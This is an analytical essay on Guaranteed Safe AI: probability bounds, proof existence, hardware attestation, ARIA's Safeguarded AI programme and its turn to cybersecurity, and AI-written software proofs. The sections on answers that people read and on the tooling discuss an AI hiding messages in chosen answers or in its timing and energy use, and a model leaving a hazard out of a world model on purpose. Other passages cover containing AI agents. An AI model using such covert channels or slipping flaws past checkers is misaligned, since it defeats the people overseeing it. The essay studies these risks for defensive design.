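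A verifier could also estimate the chance by simulating the tank many times. Suppose the switch sticks as often as the manufacturer's limit allows and a stuck switch always leads to overheating. There is still a 55% chance that the switch never sticks in 10,000 simulated hours, which would make the estimate zero. With enough computing power the estimate will approach 0.00006, but an operator who stops early may get a number that is far too low. In a simulation this simple, an operator who sees no failures in 10,000 independent hours can say with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 0.0003. But for complicated models, often nobody knows how quickly the estimate converges.

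An "asymptotic guarantee", meaning an estimate that will be right in the limit of unlimited computation, is enough to meet the paper's definition of GS AI. But according to its discussion of verifiers, strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10, and a purely asymptotic guarantee reaches only Level 6 or 7. A system can therefore meet the definition without having a strong guarantee by the paper's own standard. A converging estimate is useful for research, but it is misleading to call a system "guaranteed safe" if it has only an asymptotic guarantee.

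One of Dickson's main accusations was that advocates mostly expect proofs that effectively guarantee a 0% failure rate for AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñe pointed out in a comment that the specification can include a permitted probability of harm, and the verifier can establish a bound on that probability instead of ruling failure out. Dickson answered that Tegmark and Omohundro had written as if proofs would make harm impossible. He added that only near-certainty would be interesting for the gravest threats, since a DNA machine that makes a pathogen 1% of the time is no use to anyone.

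Martínez Suñe was right about the 2024 paper, and Dickson had better grounds for his description of the earlier one. The difference between zero and nearly zero also matters in practice. Nobody can prove that the tank will never overheat, because its switch may stick, but an upper bound of 0.00006 on the probability is both provable and useful. Dickson's stronger point is that a weaker bound may save little work. To show that a DNA machine is dangerous at most half the time, researchers would still need a model that covers nearly every route to harm.

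### Weights and outputs

Hatfield-Dodds's first objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* was that a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools. He also warned against simplifying the problem by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, because the proof would then be about a different program.

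Ammann largely agreed, but replied that GS AI does not try to prove things about large AI models. Omohundro also pointed out that the gatekeeper checks only outputs. Similarly, the decision module in the F-16 experiment examined only commands, not the networks that produced them.

The reply doesn't apply to every version of GS AI. One of Dalrymple's options requires the certificate to cover a whole neural controller before deployment. The verifier then has to reason about that network, which must be small or unusually easy to analyse. The problem also arises with a Level 4 specification. If a neural network decides what counts as a pedestrian, a proof that the car avoids pedestrians is only as reliable as that network.

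### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro argued in a comment on Dickson's post that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof exists for any safety property a system has. The theorem establishes only that a statement in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them.

A particular system is only one such structure. Suppose a tank has never overheated because it stands in a freezing shed, and the axioms don't mention the shed. Other tanks that fit the same axioms could overheat, so the axioms cannot prove that this one is safe. An engineer can add an axiom about the shed, but adding axioms does not always make every truth about a system provable. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that covers basic arithmetic,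 cannot prove some truths about whole numbers, including the statement that the axioms themselves are consistent.

This can affect a safety property. For example, a controller might keep searching for a contradiction in the axioms and switch the heater on permanently if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the heater stays off, but this cannot be proved from the axioms.

Such a search needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If a system has a finite number of states and a complete description of how one leads to the next, a checker can in principle follow every path, so every true claim that the system never reaches a bad state has a proof. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so a proof that goes through them one by one may be too long to write down. Engineers need a short proof, and neither theorem guarantees that one exists.

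Omohundro's practical advice still holds without the theorem. He argued that complex systems are unlikely to be safe by accident, so people should design them with proofs in mind. Designers can choose a structure that makes a short proof possible, as in the case of the tank's gatekeeper.

### Is the proof about this machine?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that proof certificates could help parties who distrust one another to cooperate, as inspections have helped with nuclear treaties. Dickson's fifth limitation is that a certificate does not identify the machine it describes. The machine's circuits may contain a defect or a backdoor, and the user of an internet chatbot cannot see the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

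Ammann answered that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system. In the usual method, called attestation, a chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who trusts the chip can then check remotely whether the fingerprint matches the one in the certificate. This deals with much of the chatbot problem, because users don't have to inspect the company's data centre.

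The chip still has to be trustworthy, as Ammann acknowledged. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it, which would make a forged signature harder to produce. Somebody would still have to inspect how the chips were designed and made. Attestation thus replaces continuous inspection of a whole system with trust in a smaller part of it, which is an improvement but falls short of the paper's goal of minimal trust. Attestation also covers only the computer, so a signature can show that the tank's controller is running the certified program but not that the thermometer is still in the water.

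### Answers that people read

A verified answer can still influence the person who reads it, for example through a message hidden in the details of a design. Ammann proposed that the AI prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and declining, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. The prime factorisation of 1,681 meets this requirement because 41 × 41 is the only possibility.

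Most practical questions have many acceptable answers. If 1,024 bridge designs meet a specification, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information, and further questions add more. Ammann would allow a looser version that limits this information without requiring a single acceptable answer. Commenters pointed out that the AI might also send signals through its running time or energy use, so the limit would have to cover those too.

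One of them asked what share of economically valuable work could meet the stricter requirement. The share is probably small. An engineer can often make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest acceptable design and adding a rule for ties, but the AI must then prove that no cheaper design exists, which is usually much harder than proving that one design is safe.

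## The Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

Most of the objections so far concern what engineers could build in principle. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build the kind of system that "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes. It started in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as director, and it runs until the end of 2027.

### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas:

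- **Scaffolding** would supply the languages in which people write world models and specifications, and the software that checks proofs.
- **Machine learning** would adapt frontier AI models to work with that software.
- **Applications** would use both to control physical systems, such as supply chains, with quantitative safety guarantees.

The demonstrations also had a political purpose. ARIA hoped that showing frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. On its programme page, ARIA describes the goal as a way to offer AI to customers with far less risk than a general-purpose chat service.

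The applications area has so far published only preparatory work. The team that ARIA features most prominently, SAILS, studies pharmaceutical supply chains and is led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. Its members interviewed more than 80 industry workers, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for verified AI. They are now building and testing some of these with industrial partners. ARIA reports no verified controller from the team and no proven limit on any risk. The interviews suggest how much work it takes to build a world model, even in a field that Ammann considers well suited to the approach.

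### The competition that ARIA stopped

In November 2025 ARIA was about to close applications for the second phase of the machine-learning area. Dalrymple recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop the competition immediately. Dalrymple had not realised they could, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

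His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the abilities his programme needed without ARIA's help. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved that area's £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the scaffolding, which it renamed "tooling".

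Ammann gave another reason in the programme's second thesis, which she published in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's programme page adds that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

This matters a great deal to the original plan, because a gatekeeper protects people only if all the AI's outputs pass through it. Someone who can download a dangerous model can run it without a gatekeeper, however good the proofs are. The remaining defence is to strengthen whatever the model might attack.

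ARIA therefore dropped its planned second call for physical applications and chose cybersecurity as the new focus, although existing projects could finish. Dalrymple became technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Martínez Suñé, who had responded to Dickson's claim about 0% failure rates, is now the programme's science and technology lead.

### Cybersecurity first

The new direction has a precedent in HACMS, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA had engineers build formally verified software for real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. The verified components, among them the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. The work was slow and expensive, but Ammann argues that AI can now make it cheap enough to repeat on a much larger scale.

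Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall would protect the connection between two points in such a system. He preferred information technology partly because engineers find out sooner there whether something works, and he expected AI to change society too soon for slower projects.

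ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA did not say it changed course because physical systems had proved too hard to model, but the change removed the planned test of whether they are. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and she lists whether to hold another call for applications in 2027 as an open question. The programme ends that December, so a new team would have little time to build a world model of a power grid, let alone show that it is sound.

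### What the tools are for

The tooling area now has to serve large numbers of AI agents that write proofs far longer than any person could read. Ammann wants a shared database that accepts a theorem only if a proof comes with it, so that agents can build on one another's results without having to trust one another. The work also includes a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result as a definition about as long as a dissertation.

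A direct proof may be out of reach for systems that contain neural networks, so Ammann suggests that AI search for an easily checked certificate instead. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads one of the funded projects, which studies a kind of certificate called a supermartingale. This is a function V that gives every state of a system a score of zero or more. If V is at least 1 in every unsafe state and its average never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start.

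For the water tank, let V be 1 if the switch has stuck. Otherwise, with t minutes of the hour left, let V be t × 0.000001. During the next minute the switch sticks with a probability of at most 0.000001, which takes V to 1. If it doesn't stick, V falls to (t − 1) × 0.000001. The average after that minute is therefore at most

0.000001 + (t − 1) × 0.000001 = t × 0.000001,

which is where V stood before. At the start t is 60, so the chance of overheating is at most 0.00006, the same limit as before. The checker only had to examine one step, not every possible course of the hour. In a complicated system nobody could write V by hand, but an AI could train a neural network to serve as V, and the checker would then test the same two conditions.

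As with any proof certificate, the AI that finds V need not be trustworthy. Yet Ammann writes in the second thesis that how much the programme gains from AI still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are", because AI also does other jobs. For example, a model that helps to write the description of the tank could leave out the furnace, by mistake or on purpose, and a person would have to notice because a proof checker would not detect the omission. The thesis therefore includes research on how to show human reviewers the hidden assumptions and odd cases in AI drafts. Ammann also plans to monitor whether alignment methods hold up as models improve, and whether people can still steer frontier models through 2030.

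### Would AI help in time?

Dickson's fourth limitation is about this division of labour. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but argued that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling the world and writing the specification. If that work has to wait for superhuman AI, he wrote, it will come too late to protect anyone from such AI.

Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI need not do the modelling alone. An assistant could suggest parts of a model, propose edits and look for cases that would surprise the human expert, much as coding assistants already did for programmers. She would not automate the job fully, because the AI's mistakes or bad intentions would then end up in the model. As evidence of progress, she cited miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems on which success rates had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. The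 benchmark tests proofs rather than modelling, and Dickson had already conceded the point about proofs.

The forecasts about proofs have held up well. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (July 2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level in about two years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The statement to be proved was already known and fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Proving it also required no model of the outside world.

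Goldhaber and Omohundro sketched an overly optimistic scenario in which people in 2025 would adapt an openly available AI model to replace the world's code with verified versions, so that software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers still described most software as riddled with bugs.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

That description opens Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a report on work with the formal-methods company Theorem. The researchers started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by "fuzzing" them, which means feeding them many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library.

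The researchers automatically converted these tests, which try only some inputs, into formal specifications that cover every input below 64 MB. Claude then had to prove that the program would exit normally on all such inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check that the programmer had written into the code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 entry points across the 123 libraries.

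The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. In a separate task, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard.

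The guarantees hold only for the chosen entry points and input sizes, and for a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. They cover failures, not correctness in general, so a library's proof could hold even if the library returned a wrong answer every time.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported the first published proof to cover the whole behaviour of a Linux process running an x86 program. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V and much more widely used. Like Anthropic's team, Leip's team worked on the compiled program instead of the source code, so a mistake in the compiler cannot undermine the result.

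### What is still missing

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had argued that writing proofs was one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects nonsense before it does harm, and the model tries again. The work on the 123 libraries supports his argument, but it offers much less evidence about specifications. The programmers who wrote the fuzz tests had already decided what the code must not do, and the zlib standard already defined what it should do. AI usefully translated those decisions into formal statements, but it didn't have to discover what people wanted.

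There is some evidence that AI can build models too, at least of software. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer asked a Claude model to turn a body of code into formal mathematics. A couple of short prompts led to sixteen fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but they do not accept that it settles whether the code is correct, because the proof covers only the model and specification that the AI chose. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, modelling and specification become the bottleneck. Their company sells verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Dickson reached the same conclusion two years earlier without such an interest.

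Physical systems are even harder. A computer can read all of a program's code, and processor designers publish what each instruction does. Nobody has a comparable text for a supply chain, so the SAILS team had to interview people.

Dickson was therefore right about the order in which help would arrive. It is still unclear whether help with physical systems will come too late, since the AI that proved Fermat's Last Theorem may also turn out to be good at modelling power grids. ARIA's staff put physical applications aside partly because they believed that time was short, which is close to what he had predicted and counts somewhat in his favour. His warning now looks wrong for software, where AI became useful for both modelling and proof before it was superhuman in general.

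### Is secure software AI safety?

Hatfield-Dodds has never objected to verified software, and he opened *Formal Verification is Overrated* by saying that he quite likes formal verification. He attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape but turned down an offer of co-authorship. In the discussion beneath Ammann's reply, he agreed that AI might greatly improve software security. He wrote that this would be great, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda", although it could be part of one.

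Ammann, who recommends GS AI for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, had described a wider role for it. She argued that even narrow applications could reduce catastrophic risk if they protected the infrastructure that a malicious person, or an AI acting by itself, would attack. She meant GS AI to contain only systems that are capable enough to help such a person cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover new physical principles by computation alone.

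She argued that verified software is preferable to AI that merely searches for bugs, because such AI helps attackers as much as defenders. A proof that a program has no exploitable bug of a certain kind helps only the defender, and it leaves neither side any bugs of that kind to find in the program.

Others in the discussion pointed out that AI developers need secure computers themselves. If a company builds a well-behaved and very powerful model, a hostile state may steal it and use it for something else. Security also matters to "AI control", research on getting useful work from models that may be trying to cause harm. The post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) quotes a control researcher whose "survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote computer.

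These arguments establish that software security helps with AI safety, but not that it delivers what the 2024 paper proposed, a guarantee about the effects of an AI system. The libraries that Claude verified are ordinary programs, and a proof that one of them never crashes puts no limit on what an AI might do with it. The work in ARIA's new portfolio that comes closest to the proposal is on containing AI agents. A verified container is a gatekeeper whose world model describes a computer, which engineers can describe very well. It could guarantee that an agent never opens a file outside its own folder, but not that the agent's written advice is harmless.

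A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* who had worked in cryptography raised the same difficulty in 2024. When he questioned whether anyone could formalise human values, Omohundro pointed to nearer-term goals such as provably robust voting systems. The commenter found these more feasible, but no longer saw how they could be an alternative to pausing AI. He added that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler concepts. Omohundro replied that the modest goals were a first stage, needed before anyone could build the more ambitious systems.

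### Vaporware, and a bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered, and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. A defender replied that this was unfair less than a year after the 2024 paper. He said that ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the proposal, and that no researcher he knew of had promised a major result by then.

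That was a reasonable reply at the time. Since then, AI has written proofs for real software, mostly at companies outside the ARIA programme. ARIA has not announced an AI system that controls physical equipment under a proven limit on risk, which is the part of the proposal that Hatfield-Dodds doubted most and wanted to see demonstrated. It has also cancelled the call meant to fund the next attempts.

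Hatfield-Dodds also staked $10,000 to Goldhaber's $1,000 in a bet against one of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro listed in 2024, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. He called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified a design for such a lock, including a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and has made at least three copies. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.

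At those stakes, the bet is worth taking for Hatfield-Dodds only if he thinks he has more than a ten in eleven chance of winning, or about 91%. The lock is a good test because, unlike a software library, it needs a model of metal parts that wear and bend, and a definition of "picking" that covers tools nobody has invented yet. While the two men were settling the terms, another commenter said that writing this definition would be a large part of the work.
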